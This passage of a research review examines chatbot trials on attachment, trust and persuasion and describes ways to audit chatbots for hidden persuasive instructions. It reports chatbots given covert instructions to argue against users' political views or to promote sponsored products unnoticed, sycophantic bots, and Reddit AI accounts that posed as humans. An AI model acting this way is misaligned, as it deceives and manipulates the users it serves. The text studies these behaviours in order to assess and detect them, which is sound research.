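Attachment changed differently over time. Its main measure was separation distress, or agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Separation distress was 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 1.9 points per week across all conditions. The weekly rise was 0.61 points larger for each one-unit increase in *λ*. At that rate, the gap between the coldest and warmest chatbots widens by 3.7 points from the first Friday to the last.

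The evidence for this widening gap is weak (*p* = 0.045). The rise in distress also came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. In earlier weeks, participants who were sad that the conversations had finished "this week" only had to wait until Monday for more. Some of the growth may reflect the end of the study rather than a bond that strengthened week by week.

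People also felt less connected to and understood by the chatbot, by an average of 1.7 points per week, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking versions. The researchers classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a combination they interpret as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", as in mild forms of dependence. If both trends were unrelated noise, 25 per cent of people would fall into this category by chance, so the share means little by itself. The comparison between groups is more informative. Relationship-seeking versions put one additional person in the category for every 23 who used them (one-sided *p* = 0.025).

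At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session. Participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking chatbots than to relationship-avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some may have wanted to complain, since 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

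### Emotional and political topics

Talking about feelings affected people differently from talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot. The table shows the average effect of each over the month, in points, except for intentions to seek AI companionship, where it shows the effect at the end.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding | Emotional instead of political topics |
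|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Reliance combines wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and having used its information or advice. Emotional topics raised reliance three times as much as relationship-seeking did, and their effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Over the same period, emotional conversations became less engaging relative to political ones. They began 2.6 points more engaging, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session, which would leave them about 1.6 points less engaging by the twentieth session.

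The topic of conversation may therefore affect reliance more than the chatbot's warmth does. But the two groups also had different kinds of conversation. In the political group, the chatbot argued for a policy, and people probably have less reason to act on a case for reforming the health service than on advice about sleep.

Talking to relationship-seeking chatbots for a month did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD.

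### No reported effect on political opinions

The political half of the trial looks like a direct test of whether a warm chatbot persuades better over time. The chatbot always argued for the policy being discussed, and participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The researchers also ran weekly tasks in which the chatbot discussed moral dilemmas, whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue in the study.

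Kirk and colleagues collected data on these measures but left the analysis to a separate manuscript. Their trial therefore provides no published estimate of how relationship-seeking affects political attitudes, and its findings on attachment are not evidence that people changed their minds.

In the unpublished data, about 400 people debated policy with a relationship-seeking chatbot and another 400 with a relationship-avoiding one. If support for a policy has a standard deviation of 25 points, and ratings before and after a conversation correlate at 0.9, data from one session would have an 80 per cent chance of revealing a difference of about 2 points between the two chatbots' effects. Data from twenty sessions could show whether that difference grows or shrinks.

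The result would still need careful interpretation because the political group had no neutral conversations to show how far support would have drifted without persuasion. Participants also chose from 25 topics and could switch daily, so the trial mostly tests repeated exposure to the same chatbot rather than the same argument. And a sycophantic chatbot might drop its case when the user objects, as GPT-4o often did in Jiang and colleagues' debates. Relationship-seeking could then make users more receptive but the chatbot less persistent, and these effects might cancel out.

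### Five days of personal advice

In the month-long trial, giving the chatbot a memory had almost no effect on how much people liked it, although they clearly noticed the difference. When asked whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, people gave an average answer of 84 with memory and 33 without. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, focused on personalisation. It analysed data from 992 people who had talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days.

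The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. One received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a description of the user based on a long questionnaire about personality, work, values and life events, and the third had no personal information.

Most of the change over the five days happened with all three chatbots. Closeness rose by 0.15 scale points per session, perceived competence and usefulness by 0.14 each, and people's readiness to take the chatbot's advice by 0.08. Personalisation did not significantly speed up the growth in closeness, competence or usefulness.

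Akbulut and colleagues attribute these trends to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the trial did not randomise the number of sessions, and the topic changed from day to day. The list begins with the ideals of a healthy relationship and ends with planning a difficult conversation. If everyone followed that order, the chatbot may have seemed more useful on the last day because the task was more practical. Randomising the order would have separated the two explanations.

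In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less connected to the chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas in the five-day trial they felt closer to it every day. Both results could be right, because Kirk and colleagues first asked about connection on the first Friday, after five conversations, the point at which the five-day trial ended. Closeness may rise quickly in the first week and then slowly decline.

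After the first session, personalisation had unexpectedly made people less ready to follow the chatbot's advice. Compared with the version without personal information, readiness was 0.34 points lower for the chatbot with memory and 0.39 points lower for the one with questionnaire data. The gap for the questionnaire version then shrank by 0.05 points per session, to about half its original size by the fifth.

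One suggested explanation is that people find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. This can't explain the result for the chatbot with memory, which had nothing to remember in the first session. As Akbulut and colleagues also point out, both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control chatbot. One difference was an instruction to match the user's tone, which the control prompt lacked. The early reluctance may therefore have little to do with personal information.

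After the last session, participants had to think of new uses for a household object, with help from the chatbot, and believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. People who had used the chatbot with memory accepted on average about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group (*p* = 0.027), but no more impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal facts also grew faster over the five days, although they did not rate their conversations as more intimate. Both findings come from exploratory analyses without correction for multiple tests. If they are confirmed, memory might make people more open to a chatbot's ideas without making them feel closer to it.

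### A recipe assistant and a lemonade brand

In a smaller study of both trust and persuasion, *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) had 242 people in the Netherlands use a scripted, text-based assistant (not an LLM) that suggested a recipe every weekday for three weeks. On the fifth, tenth and fifteenth days, it also recommended a lemonade from the little-known brand Belvoir, and participants rated their trust in the assistant, their attitude to the brand and their intention to buy it, all from 1 to 7.

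Average trust hardly changed (4.76, 4.74 and 4.81), so growing trust can't explain why the average attitude to the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.76 and then 4.91. People may have come to like the brand because they kept seeing its name. The researchers also asked about two brands that the assistant never mentioned, which could have served as controls, but they analysed only the answers about Belvoir.

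The evidence for trust comes from changes within individuals. The statistical model separates each person's usual level from temporary departures from it. If a woman rates her trust at 4.0, 5.5 and 5.5 over three waves, her average is 5.0, so her trust in the second wave is 0.5 above her usual level. The model tests whether people like her have a better opinion of the brand in the third wave than they usually do. This is a fairer test than comparing trusting people with sceptical ones, because it removes stable differences between them.

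People whose trust was above their own average in the second wave had better-than-usual attitudes to the brand in the third (*β* = 0.34, *p* = 0.002). There was no such link between the first and second waves, and none at either point for the intention to buy. With a *p*-value that small, the one significant result in four is unlikely to be chance, but it may not be causal. For example, a run of good recipes could improve someone's mood and raise their ratings of both trust and the brand. The statistical model also fitted the data rather poorly by several measures.

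Ischen and colleagues expected trust to make people use the assistant more often, and more frequent use to build trust, but found neither effect. However, participants earned a bonus for completing at least 80 per cent of the conversations and took part in an average of 4.7 out of 5 per week, so their frequency of use varied very little.

### Whether trust and attachment lead to persuasion

Trust and attachment may be steps towards persuasion, because people give more weight to advice from someone they trust and a chatbot can use what it has learned about them. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities of AI systems but suggests that a system could use rapport to persuade more effectively. The recipe study and the link in Talk2AI between trust in LLMs and reported opinion change both fit this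 idea.

A trial of exercise coaching provides weak evidence in the same direction. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 13 people use three versions of a WhatsApp coach over six weeks. The versions differed only in empathy, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The average increase in daily steps was still larger with the more empathetic versions, and intentions to follow advice grew faster. With so few participants, one or two who happened to start exercising at the right time could produce such a result.

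The strongest evidence against trust as a path to persuasion comes from a single-session experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about an invented city threatened by floods and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. The researchers randomly varied whether it was warm, with praise and emojis, and whether it explained its points through the user's job, studies or hobbies.

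The neutral chatbot without personal references was the most persuasive. Warmth and personal references each reduced persuasion when used alone, and a chatbot with both was no more persuasive than one with neither. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more persuaded, but neither feature detectably changed persuasion by changing trust.

These two findings are compatible because warmth's effect through trust is its effect on trust multiplied by trust's effect on persuasion. If warmth raised trust by 0.4 points and each point of trust added 5 points of persuasion, warmth would add 2 points of persuasion through trust. If warmth left trust unchanged, it would add nothing through trust, even if trust and persuasion were closely correlated. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after people had made their final decision, so some participants may have trusted the chatbot because it had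 convinced them.

The experiment is better evidence about friendly phrasing than about attachment, because a single conversation gives people little time to form a bond and "Great question" followed by an emoji conveys little warmth. But the charity experiments by Genç and colleagues gave a similar result: people trusted pessimistic chatbots less but did not donate less. In single conversations, then, trust seems more likely to accompany persuasion than to be the main way warmth produces it.

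Attachment could also increase influence over many sessions simply by bringing people back more often. In the earlier calculation, each conversation adds 6 points and half of the accumulated change remains after a week, so the total approaches 12 points with weekly conversations. If a less attached user returns only every second week, a quarter remains by the next session and the total approaches 6/(1 − 0.25) = 8 points. Attachment would then raise the total by half without making any single conversation more persuasive.

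There is some evidence for this route. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's intention to seek AI companionship, while a single session had no significant effect a month later. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Most people given a choice of response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. However, these are intentions and preferences, and a trial that pays people to keep a fixed schedule can't show how often they would come back on their own.

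Whether a familiar chatbot is also more persuasive in each conversation depends on which feelings make warmth persuasive. If warmth persuades because people enjoy the conversation or feel understood, its advantage should shrink by the twentieth session, as the engagement gap did. If it persuades because people grow attached to the chatbot, as measured by separation distress, its advantage should hold steady or grow.

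A trial could test whether attachment to a chatbot makes it more persuasive by having people talk to a warm or a plain chatbot about neutral topics for four weeks, and then presenting everyone with the same political argument. Half of each group, chosen at random, would hear it from the chatbot they knew, and the other half from a new one with the same style but a different name and no shared history. If attachment does increase persuasion, the familiar chatbot should change more minds than the new one, and this difference should be larger among people who had the warm chatbot.

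## An eight-week field experiment with covert persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, people talk to an unfamiliar chatbot about a topic the researchers chose. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built an assistant for everyday use and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against some users' views on one economic policy. These covert arguments moved opinions about a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

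### An everyday assistant with a hidden instruction

The assistant could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and users could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Because so few enrolled, the participants were probably unusually willing to try a new chatbot.

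During the first four weeks, participants did weekly tasks for pay, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the 1,422 people in the covert group, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue briefly against the user's position on universal basic income (UBI) when a conversation offered a natural opening, and otherwise to leave the subject alone. The 1,106 people in the control group kept the ordinary assistant. The 632 people in the overt group also kept it, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their position. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

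UBI is a regular cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans seem to have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up in conversations about jobs, money or the effects of AI. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy, which makes it a more realistic target for them than an issue like abortion. Most participants supported UBI, so the covert assistant argued against it with 903 people and for it with 519.

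Participants answered one question about UBI every week. In the final survey, they answered three, both before and after a short conversation, which was about UBI for the overt group and about autumn for everyone else. The answers before the conversation show the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, and the answers after it show the effect of the overt conversation. About 81 per cent of each group took the final survey, so dropout is a minor concern.

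### How often the topic came up

The covert assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the covert group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the group to see one. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to the assistant's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups got these changes. At the earlier pace, it would have taken another 11 weeks for 60 per cent of the covert group to see a mention.

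The low rate of mentions only partly explains why so many people saw none. The mentions must also have clustered among some users, presumably those who often talked about work and money. The covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person, so a rate of 3.4 per cent comes to an average of 2.2 mentions each. If these had been spread at random, about nine in ten people would have seen at least one (1 − *e*^−2.2 = 0.89).

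The assistant did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned UBI. When assigned to oppose the policy, it often began with the benefits. According to an automated classifier, it argued the assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person, and 44 per cent of the group had at least one such conversation. Those who did averaged about 2.7 over the eight weeks. The experiment is a good test of repeated use of a chatbot with a hidden goal, but it involved little repeated persuasion.

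Other political topics would have offered even fewer chances for persuasion. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for economic problems and 4.5 per cent for everyday questions about money and work.

### The two effects

The table shows how far opinions moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. For the last row, Velez and colleagues treated support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum.

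| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in a referendum | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. It was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (*p* = 0.025), but a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold. The overt effect is clear, though some of it could reflect politeness or a desire to give the expected answer, since people could easily tell what the chatbot was arguing for.

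Timing also favours the overt conversation, because participants rated UBI right after it, whereas the covert group's last conversation about UBI could have been weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt effect remained, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how much the overt effect might have faded. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support for such policies rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 57 per cent of that increase (0.206 points) remained after five weeks. If the overt effect on UBI faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.20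 SD after five weeks, six times the covert effect.

### The effect on people who heard the argument

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of assignment to the covert group, whether or not a person ever heard an argument about UBI. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the share of people who heard one because of their assignment. Among those who took the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised this share by 51 percentage points:

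0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

With unrounded figures, the result is 0.068 SD (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.14). Statisticians call this a complier average causal effect because it applies to people who receive the treatment if assigned to it but not otherwise.

The reasoning is that if 51 out of 100 people move by 0.068 SD and the other 49 don't move at all, the average movement is about 0.034. This reasoning depends on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first, called monotonicity, is that the hidden instruction did not prevent anyone from hearing an argument they would have heard from the ordinary assistant. This assumption is safe because fewer than 1 per cent of the control group heard such an argument.

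The other assumption, the exclusion restriction, is less certain. It holds that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. But about one in six people in the covert group saw only hedged mentions of UBI and never the assigned argument. The estimate of 0.068 is too high if those mentions also moved people in the intended direction, and too low if they moved people the other way. The calculation also treats someone who saw one argument the same as someone who saw ten.

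We can use the estimate to roughly divide the tenfold gap between the two effects. If rarity were the only problem, people who heard a covert argument would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the covert group's average would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five, which could be as low as 2.6 given the uncertainty in the estimate, must come from differences between hearing a covert argument and having an overt conversation, including the delay before the survey.

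### Openings, weeks and trust as moderators

If the effects of repeated persuasion add up, people who hear more arguments should change their views more. Velez and colleagues could not assign the number of arguments at random, because it depended on what users talked about. Instead, they predicted it by replaying each person's pre-treatment conversations with the hidden instruction switched on and counting how often the model brought up UBI.

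People with more predicted openings heard more arguments, averaging 1.87 in the top third and 0.78 in the bottom third. But the covert effect did not grow with the number of predicted openings. It changed by −0.003 SD for each additional SD of predicted openings (95 per cent interval −0.045 to 0.038).

That result is weaker evidence against a build-up than it seems. If every argument added the same amount, each would add 0.034 / 1.2, or about 0.028 SD. The top third heard 1.09 more arguments than the bottom third, so it should have moved about 0.03 SD further. If predicted openings roughly follow a bell curve, the averages of the two thirds are about 2.2 SD apart, so the expected slope is about 0.014, which is well inside the interval. The data do rule out that each covert argument had as large an effect as an overt conversation, because the slope would then have been about 0.18.

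People with many openings also differ from people with few. Someone who often discusses wages and taxes may have firmer opinions about economic policy, which could cancel out the effect of hearing more arguments.

The weekly surveys showed no build-up either. Their estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none were significant. A small build-up could still have gone undetected, because an effect that rose steadily to 0.034 SD would have been 0.017 SD halfway through, about the size of the standard error.

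The covert effect was 0.099 SD among the 24 per cent of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the seven days before it. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures causally. The difference could mean that the effect of a brief argument fades within days, but only 11 per cent of conversations with an opening led to a mention of UBI, so most of these people had probably not heard an argument recently. They may simply have been heavier users.

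People who trusted the assistant before the treatment moved by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 for those who did not. The direction matches the link between trust and self-reported change in Talk2AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38).

Covert persuasion moved opponents of UBI more than supporters (0.057 and 0.022 SD), while the overt conversation moved supporters more than opponents (0.42 and 0.22 SD). Supporters were evidently not harder to persuade. The covert assistant probably did worse with them because it raised arguments against UBI less often and hedged more when it did. Velez and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, but it suggests that both the number and the wording of covert arguments matter.

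### Rarity, brevity and covertness

The hidden instruction made the arguments rare and short as well as covert. Sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Users had to discuss UBI in the overt conversation, whereas someone who had asked the covert assistant about a household budget could skip over the remark.

A separate test during the four-week lead-in shows how a covert instruction can affect opinions when people do discuss the topic. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For about a week, they randomly gave it one of two hidden instructions, either to present social media as good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 SD more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.101 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after nine weeks.

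| Test | Topic | Time spent on the topic | Intent | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-week treatment | UBI | Passing remarks, if any | Hidden | 0.034 |
| Lead-in test | Social media | A paid task | Hidden | 0.168 |
| Final survey | UBI | A whole conversation | Plain | 0.36 |

The lead-in test had a different topic and comparison group, so rarity and brevity may not fully explain the gap between the first two rows, and covertness may not fully explain the gap between the last two. A balanced account contains arguments for social media too, which makes the measured difference smaller. None of the tests combined a short argument with an openly persuasive goal, so the effect of brevity can't be separated from the effect of hiding the goal.

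Other experiments suggest that each of them could matter a lot. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that halving the number of factual claims was associated with a loss of about 2.6 points, in conversations that moved opinions by 10 to 14 points. Going from 212 words to 54 is roughly two halvings, so if the number of claims falls in proportion, brevity would reduce the effect by between a third and a half.

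Hiding the intent to persuade also made a chatbot less persuasive in a shopping experiment where everyone who used the chatbot saw its recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one of the e-books using a search engine or a chatbot. The search engine placed sponsored books near the top, and 22.4 per cent of the people who used it chose one. That rose to 61.2 per cent with a chatbot told to promote sponsored books, and to 40.7 per cent with a chatbot told to promote them without being noticed. Hiding the intent cut the chatbot's advantage over search from 38.8 to 18.3 percentage points.

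The loss seems to come from the restraint needed to hide the promotion, since knowing about it made little difference to users' choices. When Salvi and colleagues warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 per cent still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. A chatbot that must avoid notice can't argue as forcefully, and it may also say less. Brevity may therefore explain part of the loss from covertness, so adding the losses from brevity and covertness together would count some of the effect twice.

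The covert arguments also came from an assistant that people had used for months, while the overt ones came from a new chatbot. The new chatbot had more time and a plainer task as well, so the result doesn't rule out that familiarity helps.

### What users noticed

The covert instruction changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of UBI. The covert group agreed more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (0.120 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (0.113 SD for both). Each difference was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.049).

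The overt chatbot was much more conspicuous. People rated it 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher on bias than the control group rated the chatbot that talked about autumn. Another comparison suggests that people would dislike open persuasion in everyday use. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages that the covert assistant had answered with a mention of UBI, and generated new replies to them under the overt instruction. A program that predicts which replies people prefer scored the overt replies 0.41 SD lower than the covert ones.

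It is less clear that a company would lose customers. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid participants for ten conversations a week, so people who no longer liked the assistant had a reason to keep using it. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

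### Laboratory effects and everyday influence

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk chatbots pose to democracy, because they guarantee a conversation that rarely happens in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues had made the same distinction a year earlier, using the political scientist John Zaller's idea that people must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. They found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but they thought chatbot campaigns were harder to expand.

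The eight-week experiment measured both effects in the same pool of volunteers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, suggests that people who volunteer for persuasion studies may not hold their beliefs very strongly. That could inflate laboratory effects in general, but it can't explain a tenfold difference between groups randomly assigned from the same pool.

Velez and colleagues go further and argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. Their figures don't quite support this. If a share *s* of users have an overt conversation, the average effect on all users is 0.36*s* SD, which exceeds the covert effect of 0.034 SD only if *s* is above 9 per cent. Tadepalli describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections in which a chatbot texted voters and 1.7 per cent replied. Even if each reply had led to a conversation as persuasive as the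 overt one, the average effect would have been 0.006 SD. Covert persuasion is weak, but it reaches people who would never agree to a political conversation. A company that runs a popular chatbot could probably get more than 1.7 per cent of its users to talk about politics, though at a greater risk of annoying them.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers kept the hidden instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade, although such training made chatbots more persuasive in the levers experiments. A company could also slant the sources its chatbot cites, or push a general political outlook across many topics instead of a single policy, though outside audits would then have more chances to detect it. The experiment may also overstate the effect, because the researchers paid people to use the assistant, steered them towards economic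 topics and chose an issue on which opinions should move easily. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues.

Real-world evidence also suggests that AI persuasion has had limited influence so far. Tadepalli points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations reached a substantial audience. He concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world.

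That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Advertisements are not conversations, so their failure is weak evidence about chatbots. Many things affect an election, and an effect of one percentage point is too small to detect when polls are off by four. The text-message campaign is more relevant. Few people replied, but that doesn't mean those who did were hard to persuade, and 10 to 20 per cent of them stayed engaged for an hour or more.

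Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, writes that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, getting people's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. The eight-week experiment supports the point about attention if attention means more than seeing a message. On the central estimates, exposure alone explains about a factor of two in a tenfold reduction. Even with a generous allowance for uncertainty, it explains only about half of the reduction on a multiplicative scale. Attention could still explain the rest, since people pay much less attention to a remark about UBI in an answer about something else than to a conversation about UBI.

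Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives the apparent lack of real-world influence more weight than the experiments, but describes a case that suggests AI can persuade people outside the lab. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, compared with about the 78th when OpenAI had paid raters judge the model's arguments. The two tests measured persuasion differently, and the Reddit accounts lied about who they were. One posed as a trauma counsellor.

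The accounts hid that they were AI but argued openly, and they wrote to people who had asked for arguments. They therefore had no trouble reaching people or getting their attention. People rarely ask for arguments in ordinary chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

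## Designing and auditing chatbots that may persuade

People rarely ask chatbots for political arguments but often ask for explanations and advice. The answers may influence them even if nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. Auditors can read what a chatbot writes or test whether it changes people's minds. Reading is far cheaper, but it can only reveal attempts at persuasion. Measuring their effect requires a trial with people, sometimes a very large one.

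### Counting persuasive techniques

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) measures how often five models use persuasive techniques in everyday conversations. The researchers took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations, and turned each into a one-sentence question. An LLM then played the user, replying in one of 15 styles, such as venting or correcting. The researchers ran each model both with a bare request for the next reply and with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 prompts).

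Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reply with up to three techniques from an existing list of 40. For example, telling a smoker that millions of people have been in the same position counts as social proof, and explaining how nicotine patches reduce cravings counts as a logical appeal.

Without the instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 per cent of replies, and framing, which means presenting something in a particular light, in 34.3 per cent. In conversations about mental health, encouragement was the most distinctive technique, at 53.1 per cent compared with 19.6 per cent overall. The simulated user's style made little difference. Four of the models had fairly distinct profiles:

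| Model | Techniques it used more than average (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Logical appeal (+9.2), evidence (+8.0) |
| Qwen3 | Positive emotional appeal (+11.1), affirmation (+7.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reciprocity (+7.5), prompting the user to reflect (+6.9) |
| GPT-5 | Framing (+8.3) |

To check the labels, two people coded 53 replies. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa:

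*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of replies on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.847 for all decisions pooled together, but averaged only 0.597 across techniques. Rare techniques can explain this gap. Suppose each person finds a threat in one of the 53 replies, but in different replies. They agree on 51 replies, or 96 per cent, but they would also agree on about 96 per cent by chance, so kappa is about zero. A sample of 53 replies is too small to check 40 techniques.

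Gemini's labels, including those for its own replies, were even less reliable. Only 58.3 per cent were correct, even though Poungpeth and colleagues accepted a label if either person had used it. If Gemini mislabels some writing styles more than others, as a fallacy classifier may, some of the differences between models could be labelling errors.

Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect labels would not measure influence. The list includes a lot of ordinary explaining, and logical appeals were most common (82 per cent) in conversations based on the forum for simple explanations. The labels also don't record which side an argument supports, so a chatbot that gives two arguments for rent control and two against gets the same count as one that gives four against. And because the users were LLMs, the audit could not show whether people's opinions changed.

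The comparison with people has similar limits. Among 372 popular comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4 per cent contained a persuasion technique and 22.6 per cent contained a logical appeal. The commenters used more negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did. These differences don't make the commenters less persuasive, and if their comments were shorter than the models' replies, they also had less room for techniques.

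Counting dialogue features may be more useful for noticing that a chatbot has changed. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, and prompting the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7 per cent. An auditor could treat a similar shift in a public chatbot as a sign of new instructions, but it is unknown how often that would raise false alarms.

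### Looking for hidden instructions

Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same prompts become more political. Some cases are obvious without an audit, as in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The hidden instruction about UBI in the eight-week experiment was subtler, but an auditor who knew what to look for could still have found it with little effort.

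Suppose the ordinary assistant mentions UBI in 1 per cent of its answers to questions about jobs and money. With the hidden instruction, the share rises to 11 per cent, the rate at which the covert assistant used such openings. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error. The auditor then needs

2.8² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.10² ≈ 85

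questions before the change and another 85 after it.

In practice, auditors would not know the topic, and searching many topics produces more false alarms. The covert assistant also argued against each user's position, so averaging its answers to supporters and opponents could cancel out the two slants. Auditors would need to compare its answers across test accounts that state different opinions. They would also have to test the finished app, because a hidden instruction may be missing from the version of the model that a company offers to programmers.

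### A trial of repeated conversations

An audit of the text can't show whether a dialogue feature makes a chatbot more influential over several weeks. For that, an auditor could combine methods that researchers have so far mostly used in separate studies. Suppose the question is whether a warm tone makes a chatbot more persuasive about a road toll over four weekly sessions. The trial could work like this:

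1. Randomise one feature. Half the participants get a warm chatbot and half a plain one, with the same facts and messages of similar length. Readers who don't know which version they are seeing check that only the warmth differs. This matters because the steering vector in Kirk and colleagues' trial made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer.
2. Keep a no-persuasion arm for each version. Half of each group hears arguments for the toll, and the other half talks about something unrelated. These four groups make it possible to test whether warmth moderates persuasion.
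3. Measure attitudes before the first session and after every session. A separate questionnaire asks what people think now, not how far they have moved. The chatbot doesn't ask, since people may be polite to it.
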